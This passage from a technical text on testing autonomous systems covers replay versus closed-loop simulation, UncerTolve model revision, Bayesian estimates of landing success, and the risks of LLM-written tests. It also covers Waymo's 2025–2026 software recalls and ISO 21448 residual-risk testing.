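The engineers could feed the recorded camera images to the repaired network without the simulator, but this can only show that the first command changed, not that the drone would then have landed safely. If the repaired network makes the drone climb where the old one kept descending, the next recorded image still shows the view from the old, lower position.

Recorded traffic causes the same problem for cars. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave a car a plausible new path in 2,636 recorded scenes while the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. At least one vehicle collided with the car in 83% of the scenes. The researchers had chosen paths that would conflict with the recorded traffic, so this is not a typical rate, but it shows that a replay can make a reasonable manoeuvre look like a failure. When learned traffic models controlled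 the other vehicles, the average number of vehicles per scene that caused a collision with the car fell from 0.98 to 0.14 for the best model. A simulator with reactive traffic is therefore much better than a replay, but engineers still have to check who caused each collision.

For software agents, engineers can replay part of a recorded run and execute the rest. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every call an agent makes to its language model and tools. In one incident, a user wants to sell about $1,000 worth of shares, but the agent sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. To test a new limit on order size, Chronicle replays the model's recorded request and runs the repaired trading tool on it. If it also replayed the tool's response, the test would return the recorded sale whether or not the limit worked.

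Chronicle's tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the repaired code in all six incidents that Chawla and Koul built. These were small examples with simulated models, and every repair was a check written into a tool. If engineers retrain the language model instead, its recorded requests are out of date, so the engineers have to run the new model live, and more than once because its answers vary.

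### How UncerTolve revises a test model

The drone operator's logs of thousands of flights that nobody complained about may also contradict the test model. Zhang, Ali and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Wise Evolution of Test Ready Models*, present UncerTolve, the U-Test tool that compares a model written in UncerTum with operational data and suggests changes to the model. A person decides which changes to make.

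The modeller first adds code that lets the state machines run as a program, and builds a driver that sends them the recorded data in the original order. As the model runs, UncerTolve checks whether the data satisfy the invariant of the state that the model has reached. If they don't, it looks for another state that fits:

- If no state fits, the modeller corrects the current state or adds a new one.
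- If exactly one other state fits, the modeller adds a transition to it.
- If several fit, the modeller checks whether some of them are duplicates, then adds any missing transitions.

Suppose a drone's log records it hovering at 8 m after a gust. The drone's model allows hovering only between 10 and 15 m, so no state in the model matches the log. The chief pilot has to decide whether hovering at 8 m is acceptable and belongs in the model, or the drone did something wrong. The modeller repeats the run until it produces no errors.

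UncerTolve then counts how often the system took each transition out of a state and writes the frequency beside the expert's belief. In Zhang and colleagues' illustrative example, the modeller had rated one transition "likely", and its frequency in the data was 92.1%. If the belief and the frequency disagree, UncerTolve alerts the modeller but doesn't overwrite the belief. For the drone, the chief pilot believed to degree 0.1 that it would hold in a gust. If it held in 41 of 100 recorded gusts, the pilot would have to explain the difference or change the degree of belief.

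The last step uses Daikon to look for rules that nobody wrote down. Ernst, Perkins and colleagues (2007) describe this program in *The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants*. Daikon tries 75 kinds of rule on the recorded values, for example that a value is constant, stays within a range or is always smaller than another. It reports the rules that held throughout the recordings, unless they could easily have held by chance. From the drone's logs, it might report that the touchdown speed never exceeded 0.4 m/s. UncerTolve translates such rules into OCL, and the modeller accepts, edits or rejects them.

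An inferred rule can also split a state in two. In Zhang and colleagues' example, Daikon found that a second component was active in one of the states. The modeller added this condition to the state and created a new state for the rare case when the component was inactive. The 92.1% then became 91.0% for the original state and 1.1% for the new one.

The drone's testers could isolate glare in the same way, but only if the logs record whether the marking was visible. The network's output would not be enough, because the network identified a puddle as the pad. Like UncerTum and UncerTest, UncerTolve could work with a neural network, but it can't find a condition that no recorded value reflects.

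### What changed in the GeoSports model

Zhang and colleagues evaluated UncerTolve on one conventional industrial system, GeoSports, with data from five real bandy games. The belief elements in the table are the parts of the model that carry an expert's belief:

| | Initial model | Final model | Increase as a share of the final model | Increase as a share of the initial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
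| Belief elements | 49 | 99 | 51% | 102% |
| States | 82 | 100 | 18% | 22% |
| Transitions | 106 | 134 | 21% | 26% |

Zhang and colleagues report that UncerTolve "evolved" 51% of belief elements, 18% of states and 21% of transitions. These figures are net additions divided by the size of the final model. The percentages exclude elements that the modellers changed without adding or removing anything, including most of the 56 they refined in the Daikon step.

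Even after several workshops with the industrial partner to discuss the initial model, running it on the data exposed 11 missing states and 12 missing transitions. But the percentages only measure how much the model changed, so they would be just as high if half of the new states were wrong. They don't measure how many failures the changes prevented.

The final check used data from the same games used to develop the model, and five transitions had no data. Zhang and colleagues left generating tests from the revised model to future work. A stronger evaluation would revise the model with four games and count the events in the fifth that each model, old and revised, fails to explain. It would then generate tests from both models and compare the faults those tests find.

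### Combining a belief with 200 landings

UncerTolve leaves it to the modeller to reconcile a belief with a frequency. Bayesian statistics offers a rule for combining them. Suppose an expert expects 98% of landings to succeed, and 170 of the next 200 do, which is 85%. A Beta distribution can describe the expert's belief as if it came from $m$ earlier landings, of which a share $p$ succeeded. After $s$ successes in $n$ new landings, the estimate is:

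$$\hat p = \frac{mp + s}{m + n}$$

The result depends heavily on $m$, the weight of the belief:

| Weight of the belief | Calculation | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 landings | (9.8 + 170) / 210 | 86% | 81% to 90% |
| 1,000 landings | (980 + 170) / 1,200 | 96% | 95% to 97% |

The second range doesn't include the 85% that the operator observed. The weight given to the expert's belief should therefore depend on evidence, not on how sure the expert feels. If the expert has watched 20 landings, the belief should count for at most 20 landings, and the estimate is again 86%.

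A confident belief is most dangerous when the environment has changed, because the estimate adjusts slowly. Suppose 98 of the first 100 landings succeeded in a dry summer, but only 72 of the next 100 in a wet autumn. With a prior belief weighted as 1,000 landings, the estimate falls only from 98% to 96%, although the actual success rate fell by 26 percentage points. If the autumn weather continued, it would take almost 400 more landings for the estimate to fall to 90%.

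The weaker belief only partly solves this problem, because its 86% is close to the average for the 200 landings but too low for summer and too high for autumn. If the testers keep separate counts for dry and wet pads, a belief with a weight of 10 gives 74% for the autumn landings.

Before combining the expert's belief with the data, the testers should also check how surprising the data would be if the expert were right. Under the belief with a weight of 1,000, the chance of 30 or more failures in 200 landings is less than one in a billion. The testers should investigate a result like this, and averaging it with the belief would hide the conflict between them.

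### Faults that become rules

Suppose the drone's log marks every flight as landed once the motors stop, and the worst landing was 45 cm from the centre of the pad. Daikon could report that landings are always within 45 cm. When an inferred rule is looser than the original, UncerTolve's guidelines let the modeller group the states concerned, adopt the new rule or change nothing. If the modeller adopts the new rule, every recorded miss between 30 and 45 cm becomes an acceptable landing, and later tests will pass drones that miss by up to 45 cm. Ernst and colleagues warn that inferred rules reflect the program as built and the inputs it received, as well as its purpose.

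Language models that write tests from existing code make the same mistake. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) inserted faults into 145 past changes to three ordinary software projects, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and had a language model write tests for the faulty code. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After several later changes to the projects, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still enforced the fault.

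Test-generation tools typically keep a test only if it passes on the current code, so they discard tests that reveal a fault in that code. Charoosaei and colleagues conclude that people need to validate generated tests.

The drone's 30 cm limit should come from what customers and bystanders need, and the testers should never loosen it to fit the logs. They can restrict Daikon to learning from landings that a separate source has confirmed as good. They should also check every revised rule against known failures, because a revision that lets the flower-bed landing pass is wrong.

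### Tests that fit one incident

A network could pass the reconstructed landing because it has learned to recognise that customer's fence. Chawla and Koul's results show how little a single recording can check. They made 192 small changes to the repaired tools in their six incidents, such as replacing "greater than" with "greater than or equal to" in a limit. No test built from the recordings could have detected 110 of these changes, because each recording contains only one input. An order far above the limit, for example, can't show whether the limit is exactly right. None of the undetected changes let the recorded unsafe action through, but they might have let others through.

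The remedy is to keep the cause and vary everything else, so the drone's testers should hide the marking in many different gardens, at several times of day, with and without wind. They also need tests in which the marking remains visible on a wet pad and the drone should land normally. Otherwise, a network that refuses to land after any rain would pass every test in the family.

### Held-out variants

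The new tests are the best examples of the failure, so engineers will want to train the repaired network on them. If it then passes those tests, it may have learned only those cases. For example, the small language model that Singh and colleagues trained on altered terminal tasks improved far less on altered tasks from another source.

The testers should therefore set aside some variants before the repair begins and keep them from both the training software and the engineers. If they make ten variants in each of ten gardens and hold out 30 at random, the network will probably have trained in every garden used in the test. Holding out all the variants from three gardens is a better check. Holding out a different cause, such as leaves on the marking, would show whether the network has learned to deal with a hidden marking or only with glare.

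Held-out tests also become less reliable when engineers reuse them on successive versions. A repaired network that still fails in 10% of glare landings has a 12% chance of passing 20 independent held-out tests. If engineers try ten such versions with independent results, there is a 73% chance that at least one passes all 20. They may then release that version and see the failure recur in service, as happened after some of Waymo's repairs. For the final decision, testers need variants that no earlier version has faced. If the chosen version passes 59 of these new tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that it fails in less than 5% of such conditions.

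### Data from conditions that have gone

Once the engineers retrain the network, the 170 successes in 200 landings no longer apply to the version in service, and adding new landings to the same total would obscure the effect of the retraining. The same is true if the operator moves to another city or installs a better camera.

Each count therefore needs a date, a software version and a description of the conditions. The testers can start a new count for each version and use the old results only as a weak prior belief, perhaps with the weight of 10 landings. To account for gradual changes, they can reduce the weight of old landings over time. If they halve it every three months, a landing from a year ago counts one-sixteenth as much as a new one.

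Discounting old counts causes a problem when conditions recur. By autumn, last winter's snowy landings will have lost most of their weight, just before the snow returns. The testers should therefore let old counts fade but keep the tests. If the operator replaces all shiny pads with matt ones, the glare tests should no longer affect the estimated success rate, but the testers can keep them in case a customer puts out an old pad.

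### Language models that write follow-up tests

Reconstructing an event and inventing variants takes a lot of work, so several groups have given parts of it to language models. The most complete plan is *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026), an early-stage design for testing drones. A language model would turn a tester's aim into a structured scenario, and an agent would set it up in whichever simulator the team uses. The simulation would produce a single record of what the drone did and how its surroundings, including wind and satellite signal, changed at each moment. Finally, a language model would read this record, suggest why the drone failed and propose further tests.

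In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a search-and-rescue drone loses sight of a missing person near dense trees, during a gust and with a poor satellite signal. Follow-up tests could strengthen the gust, change the person's path or weaken the signal earlier. Agrawal and colleagues report no evaluation of AutonomyLens. They mention that automating such work could reduce validation effort by 50% to 80%, but this figure comes from initial interviews with practitioners. They also warn that a language model may confidently give one explanation for a failure with several causes. They want every explanation to cite particular moments in the record, and developers to review every proposed test.

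An earlier drone-testing system, AutoSimTest, does have experimental results. *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025) reports that the system's agents could effectively test a range of drone systems and analyse their flight logs.

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether its variants keep the cause of the original failure. It starts with 30 failures of Autoware, a driving system built from separate modules rather than an end-to-end learned controller. A search tool had found all of these failures in simulation, not on the road. For each failure, a language model describes the cause, using the scenario and the record of the run. The model then proposes changes to the traffic, route or weather that should preserve this cause, and a rule-based program turns these changes into a file that the simulator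 can run.

Six language models each wrote two variants of every failure, and the comparison used the first of each pair, 180 in all. The same models also wrote 180 variants from only a summary of the scenario and a label such as "collision". Reviewers then judged whether each variant had failed for the original reason:

| | Bug2Scenario | Summary and label only |
|---|---|---|
| Some failure occurred | 94 | 87 |
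| The original cause was clearly preserved | 65 | 53 |
| The cause was clearly or partly preserved | 99 | 80 |

The difference in clearly preserved causes could be due to chance (p = 0.104). It is statistically significant if partly preserved causes also count (p = 0.011), but that test treats the 180 pairs as independent even though they came from only 30 failures. For failures involving a collision, Bug2Scenario clearly preserved the cause in only 11% of variants, about 4 percentage points less than the simpler method. Newer models may do better than the six used, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

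Another 132 attempts, which used feedback from earlier runs, produced a clear success for three of the nine failures that still lacked one. All three came in the first two of four rounds of feedback. A team that uses such a tool should therefore expect to discard most variants, and should check the cause of each failure as well as its label. For example, if a gust pushes a drone into the flower bed, that run can't show whether a repair for glare works.

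Restricting what the language model does can reduce these errors. *Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (2026) describes NL2Test, which builds software tests from recorded traces. Its developers found that many failures came from invented data fields, unstable checks and code that would not run. They now use the model only to interpret meaning, such as matching a recorded request to a step in a business process, and use ordinary code for everything it can calculate.

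Language models can also write tests from accident reports. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026), one agent shortens the description of a real crash, a second writes a test scenario, and a third refines it. The first agent also replaces crashes that the chosen system can't reconstruct with other descriptions. This keeps the tests runnable, but it can remove the conditions that the testers have not modelled. If the drone's simulator draws every pad as dry and matt, such a filter would discard the customer's report of the flower bed. The testers should keep a list of the discarded reports and use it to decide what to add to the simulator next.

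## Waymo's recalls from December 2025 to November 2026

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has had to repair its software several times after events on the road. US law makes part of that work public, because a company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles must report the defect and its remedy to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways* explains that a Waymo recall is a notice that the company intends to fix its software, and that the cars may stay in service.

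Five recalls concern conditions that Waymo's cars met on the road. The figures for the two November 2026 recalls come mainly from AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which summarises both filings.

| Condition | Filing | Vehicles | Events given | Waymo's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 25E084, December 2025 | 3,067 | 12 citations | Software update, 5 to 17 November 2025 |
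| Flooded roads | 26E026, May 2026 | 3,791 | 1 | Operating restrictions from 20 April 2026 |
| Freeway construction | 26E035, June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 | Software update, 16 to 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 26E086, November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 | No freeway rides, update in development |
| Officers directing traffic | 26E087, November 2026 | 4,488 | 1 collision | Software update, mid-September to 6 November 2026 |

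Waymo's filings don't separate the trained parts of its driving software from the hand-written rules, so any of these faults could lie in either.

### School buses and a change in prediction

Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm. Waymo's cars also had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how the feature came to override the stop:

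1. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a changed method for predicting what other road users will do. Most of the fleet received it in mid-September.
2. A car with this software slowed or stopped for a school bus, as it should.
3. The new method sometimes led the software to classify the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The older feature then moved the car on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

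The condition was already known, so a longer list of conditions would not have helped. Testing the new prediction method by itself might also have missed the fault, because the harm came from how another part of the software used the prediction. A closed-loop test in which the car has to keep waiting for a bus fits this fault, and testers would have to repeat it after updates that seem unrelated to buses.

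Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. In October, engineers noticed that such events had become more frequent and found the cause. All affected cars had been repaired by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

NHTSA had opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report of a single incident. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought there had very likely been others. The Austin school district counted 19 incidents in the 2025–26 school year. Atlanta's schools counted six from May onward, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). Any Atlanta incidents that happened before the August release had a different cause.

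### School-bus events after the repair

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But the Austin school district told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these may have involved cars still waiting for the update. Wilkins' *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses* reports that at least one violation came after 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children travel to and from school, and Waymo declined.

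One later event had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board reports these preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the bus's cameras, this event would look much like the earlier ones, but the November repair could not have prevented it. To cover it, testers would have to treat the assistant as part of the car's environment and include wrong answers in the test model.

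On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished the repair, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The agency also wants to find out what caused those later incidents.

The repair could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months, whereas the query came almost a year after the repair. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in those two months and 24 in the following year, most would have come after the repair, even though the monthly rate fell from ten to two.

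Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no school-bus citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is some evidence of progress, but an event leads to a citation only if someone records it and acts on it, and the first event Waymo found in 2025 did not lead to one. Schools were also closed for part of the period. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* reports that Waymo favours further discussion of how recall procedures should apply to vehicle software that keeps changing.

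### A flood that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might be unable to cross, slowed down and kept going. Engadget reports that the flood swept the car away.

The software had detected the water but responded wrongly, so a monitor for unfamiliar inputs would have added little. Slowing down is a sensible reaction to dust or light rain, but a car has to stop before deep water. The choice of test oracle also matters, because one that checked only whether the car detected the flood and slowed down would have passed this car.

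The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. These measures did not change how the cars responded to a flood. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and the agency required it to describe that remedy in an amended report.

The restrictions work only if Waymo knows in advance where water is likely to collect. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its robotaxis were entering flooded streets. That suggests the April restrictions had not kept the cars away from every flood.

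### Thirteen cars in freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. It knew that construction would be an issue. Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* that Pierre Kreitmann, a Waymo software engineering director, said at the launch that construction and police activity can be different on freeways.

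The first events in the recall filing happened in Phoenix, where one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo states in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars did not recognise the signs. It restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

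On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, described a car that sped up in the construction zone while police chased it, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

Waymo's filing attributes the Bay Area events to software that did not recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The two causes call for different tests. If the car didn't recognise the zone, testers should vary the cones, signs and lighting. If it entered the zone to avoid another hazard, such as a slow truck, testers should include that hazard beside the cones, because the car might correctly handle a scene with only cones.

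The 13 events happened on only three days. Cars in a fleet run much the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next will probably mishandle it too. If all seven Bay Area cars met the same closure, testers have learned about only one difficult scene. An operator that detects the first event quickly could reroute the rest of the fleet.

Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May and decided on 8 June to issue a recall. All the affected cars had new software by 29 June. It was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave its remote assistants more scope to help a car that had entered a zone.

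Sources give different dates for Waymo's return to freeways. Waymo wrote in its filing that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the update. But *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported on 30 July that the cars would return to Bay Area freeways in the coming days. *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) dates the first return, in Phoenix, to 29 July. The June date may refer to driving without paying passengers, but the filing doesn't specify this.

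### Eleven more after the repair

Waymo's cars were in closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more times on 9 November. AutoSpies gives both numbers, and Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) confirms the total of 11 and the three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these cases.

In the best-known case, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A spokesman for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said this happened on 5 November, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It is unclear whether these are the same three cases that the recall accounts place on 9 November.

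The date matters because Waymo changed its operating scope on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. If three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, the change was not enough, but that doesn't follow if the only group of three was the one on 5 November, before the change. Infobae explicitly places three events after the change, so two separate groups seem more likely.

Also on 6 November, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic so workers could clear debris. Several officers had to block its path with their vehicles, according to Freedom Bunker.

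On 11 November, the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". It pointed out that the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after corrective action for the May incidents. Waymo also suspended commercial freeway rides in its other markets, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November, Waymo filed the recall for closed freeway lanes. It was still working on the remedy when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported the filing.

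The June repair therefore did not end this class of event. It is harder to tell whether the repair made such events rarer. Comparing the 13 events before the repair with the 11 after it would require knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly in each period, which Waymo has not given. Freeway service had also expanded to Miami in May and Austin in September. The count of 11 starts on 1 October, so it does not cover August and September.

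The cause may have changed as well. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. Waymo attributes the later events to "unusual circumstances", which could mean a rare form of the old fault or a new fault.

### An officer hidden from view

The other November recall stems from a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police officers were directing traffic. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward. It collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

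When the car moved, its cameras may have shown what looked like an ordinary clear intersection. The right action depended on the officer's signal, which was no longer visible. Neither a test that used single images nor a simulation that always kept the officer in view could reveal this fault. Testers would need to hide the officer for different lengths of time after the signal and check that the car kept waiting.

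Waymo's report of a crash in Austin in May probably describes the same collision, though nothing confirms the match. In the version reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), the car stops at an intersection with police officers, waits for crossing traffic to clear and drives on. It then collides with a passenger car that an officer has directed into the intersection. The report lists a speed of 8 mph and no injuries, but does not mention anything hiding the officer. Engineers who rebuilt the scene from this report alone could easily leave out the condition that caused the collision.

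Waymo began updating its cars for this fault in mid-September and finished on 6 November, six months after the collision and on the same day as the incident on Interstate 280. The update concerned hand signals at intersections, so it may not have covered patrol cars slowing traffic on a freeway. A tester has to include these as separate conditions, even though a human driver would see both as instructions from the police.

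### Missing information about Waymo's tests

The recall reports contain very little about testing. Waymo mentions "successful validation" of the school-bus repair before its release, but does not describe the tests or their results. The filing for the freeway repair lists what the software was supposed to do better, but gives no test results.

The closed-lane events may have returned for several reasons. The tests may have included too few kinds of closure, or simulated cones may have been easier to recognise than real ones. The engineers may have tested the repair only on the closures they used to develop it. Waymo's list of planned closures may also have been incomplete, which a test of the driving software would not detect. The public record does not show which of these happened, or even whether any testing step was done badly.

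Good tests can also miss a rare fault. Suppose a repaired car wrongly enters one closure in 1,000. It has a 94% chance of passing all 59 of 59 independent tests. If the fleet then meets 10,000 closures, the cars will wrongly enter about ten of them. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, testers would need about 3,000 tests without a failure, and those tests would have to resemble the closures the cars will meet.

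### The comparison with human drivers

Waymo often answers criticism with its crash record. It claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026). In December 2025, it also claimed one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians. Its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis of federal data in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

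These figures may be correct and still not resolve the regulators' concerns. None of the 24 reported freeway events in the two recalls appears to have involved a collision, so they would not raise Waymo's crash rate, however close the cars came to workers. A particular hazard shows up in crash rates only after it has caused enough crashes. Crash rates also combine all kinds of driving, so a car could be much safer than a human overall but worse in construction zones.

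Waymo made a narrower claim about school buses, that its cars handle them better than human drivers do. Its Safety Board considered how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the filing does not give the human rate or Waymo's own. Human drivers did poorly in the January event in Austin, where five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Checking Waymo's claim would require the number of stopped buses its cars met and the share they passed illegally, with the same figures for human drivers on similar roads.

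Federal investigators are also examining a collision that is not part of these recalls. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. The agency had not determined the probable cause when it published its preliminary account.

The California DMV wants evidence that Waymo's driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, and will review Waymo's corrections before deciding whether to lift the freeway ban. It has not made the cars' return to freeways depend on Waymo's overall crash rate.

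## Deciding whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable

California's regulator has to decide what evidence would let Waymo's cars back onto freeways, and the drone's operator faces the same decision on a smaller scale. Its engineers have repaired the glare fault, and the new version passes its tests. Someone now has to judge the remaining risk, including the risk from conditions nobody has listed.

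Carmakers have a standard for this judgement, ISO 21448. It covers harm from a vehicle whose parts all work as designed, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but a drone operator can use its method. Glare would be the kind of hazard it covers, because no part of the drone broke.

### What ISO 21448 requires

The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, as Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) explain in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. For the drone, they might contain:

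| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a dry pad in calm air | Area 2: a gust of 11 m/s near the ground |
| Unknown | Area 4: a purple fence that nobody thought of | Area 3: glare, before the customer's photograph |

The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. Glare moved from area 3 to area 2 because of the photograph, and would move to area 1 after a successful repair. Nobody can list what is left in area 3, so the operator has to estimate its size indirectly.

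Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the work that the standard requires before release:

1. Specify the system and identify behaviour that could cause harm.
2. Set an acceptance criterion, the level of risk above which the system is unacceptable.
3. Look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. If necessary, change the system or restrict its use, then repeat the analysis.
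4. Choose test methods, and give each a validation target that would show that the system meets the criterion.
5. Test the known hazardous scenarios, then search for unknown ones, for example by driving on real roads for long periods.
6. Review the results and argue for or against release.

During operation, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and check, among other things, whether the risk estimate made at release was accurate.

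### From an acceptance criterion to a number of landings

The standard's worked example is automatic emergency braking. If a car brakes for no reason, the driver behind may run into it. In the example, the system is acceptable if it brakes needlessly no more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions, a rate testers can take from traffic statistics.

Choosing a benchmark is partly an ethical decision. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that reducing overall harm is only a starting point. Delivery drones might injure fewer people than delivery vans but create a new danger for children playing in gardens.

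Suppose the drone's operator accepts at most one injury in a million landings. If someone is nearby in 2% of missed landings, and the drone hits that person in 5% of those cases, one miss in 1,000 causes an injury. The operator can then accept up to one miss in 1,000 landings.

If misses occur independently and at a constant rate $A$ per landing, the chance of seeing none in $n$ landings is $e^{-An}$. The testers want a drone that is worse than the limit to pass with a probability of at most $\alpha$, so they need

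$$n = \frac{-\ln \alpha}{A}$$

With $A$ = 0.001 and $\alpha$ = 0.05, this gives 2,996 landings without a miss. Counting injuries directly would have taken about three million.

That saving depends on the 2% and the 5%. If the drone misses mostly on sunny evenings after rain, when people sit outside, someone might be nearby in 10% of misses. The acceptable rate would fall to one miss in 5,000, and the test would need about 15,000 landings.

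ISO 21448 does not prescribe a confidence level. Betschinske and colleagues report that the standard's example uses 67%, and that 99% would require 4.6 times the distance. The formula above gives a factor of about 4.2, and a factor of 4.6 would correspond to a starting level of 63%. Either way, a reader who sees only "passed" can't tell how demanding the test was.

If the drone misses once during the 2,996 landings, it fails the test. A test that allows one miss needs 4,744 landings. If the testers extend the test to that length only after seeing a miss, they give a bad drone a second chance to pass. A drone with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 would then pass one test or the other 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

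Betschinske and colleagues examined ten ways to reduce the amount of testing, including simulation, scenario-based tests and separate tests of redundant components. They found that all ten had gaps or other substantial shortcomings, and that none could fully replace field tests. One promising approach, extreme value analysis, uses how close each run came to failure, such as the drone's distance from the centre of the pad. In studies of car collisions, it needed much less driving than simply counting collisions, but the results depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness.

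### No misses in 3,000 landings

Now suppose the new version completes 3,000 landings without a miss. If it misses each landing with probability $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. Setting that to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998$$

This is about 1 in 1,000. A handy approximation is to divide 3 by the number of tests.

The bound means that a drone with a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 would have had less than a 5% chance of completing the test without a miss. Concluding that this drone has a 95% probability of being better than 1 in 1,000 would also require a prior, which describes how plausible each miss rate seemed before the test. A uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible, requires the same 2,996 landings. Jeffreys' prior, which statisticians also usually regard as uninformative, requires only 1,921. Betschinske and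 colleagues recommend the uniform prior until there is an accepted way to build other knowledge into the prior.

A good overall figure can also hide a weak result for one condition. If only 60 of the 3,000 landings were on wet pads, the upper bound for wet pads is about 1 in 20. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which is about laser-based object detection in cars, notes that earlier work on such targets does not examine whether a target met in one condition is also met in another.

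Averages can also hide how severe failures are. *When and How Severely* (2026) studies vision-language-action models that drive cars. Two disturbances can cause the same average error in the car's path but carry different risks if one causes mostly mild failures and the other mostly severe ones. The drone's operator should therefore record how far each miss was from the pad and what the drone hit.

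### Estimating how much nobody has seen

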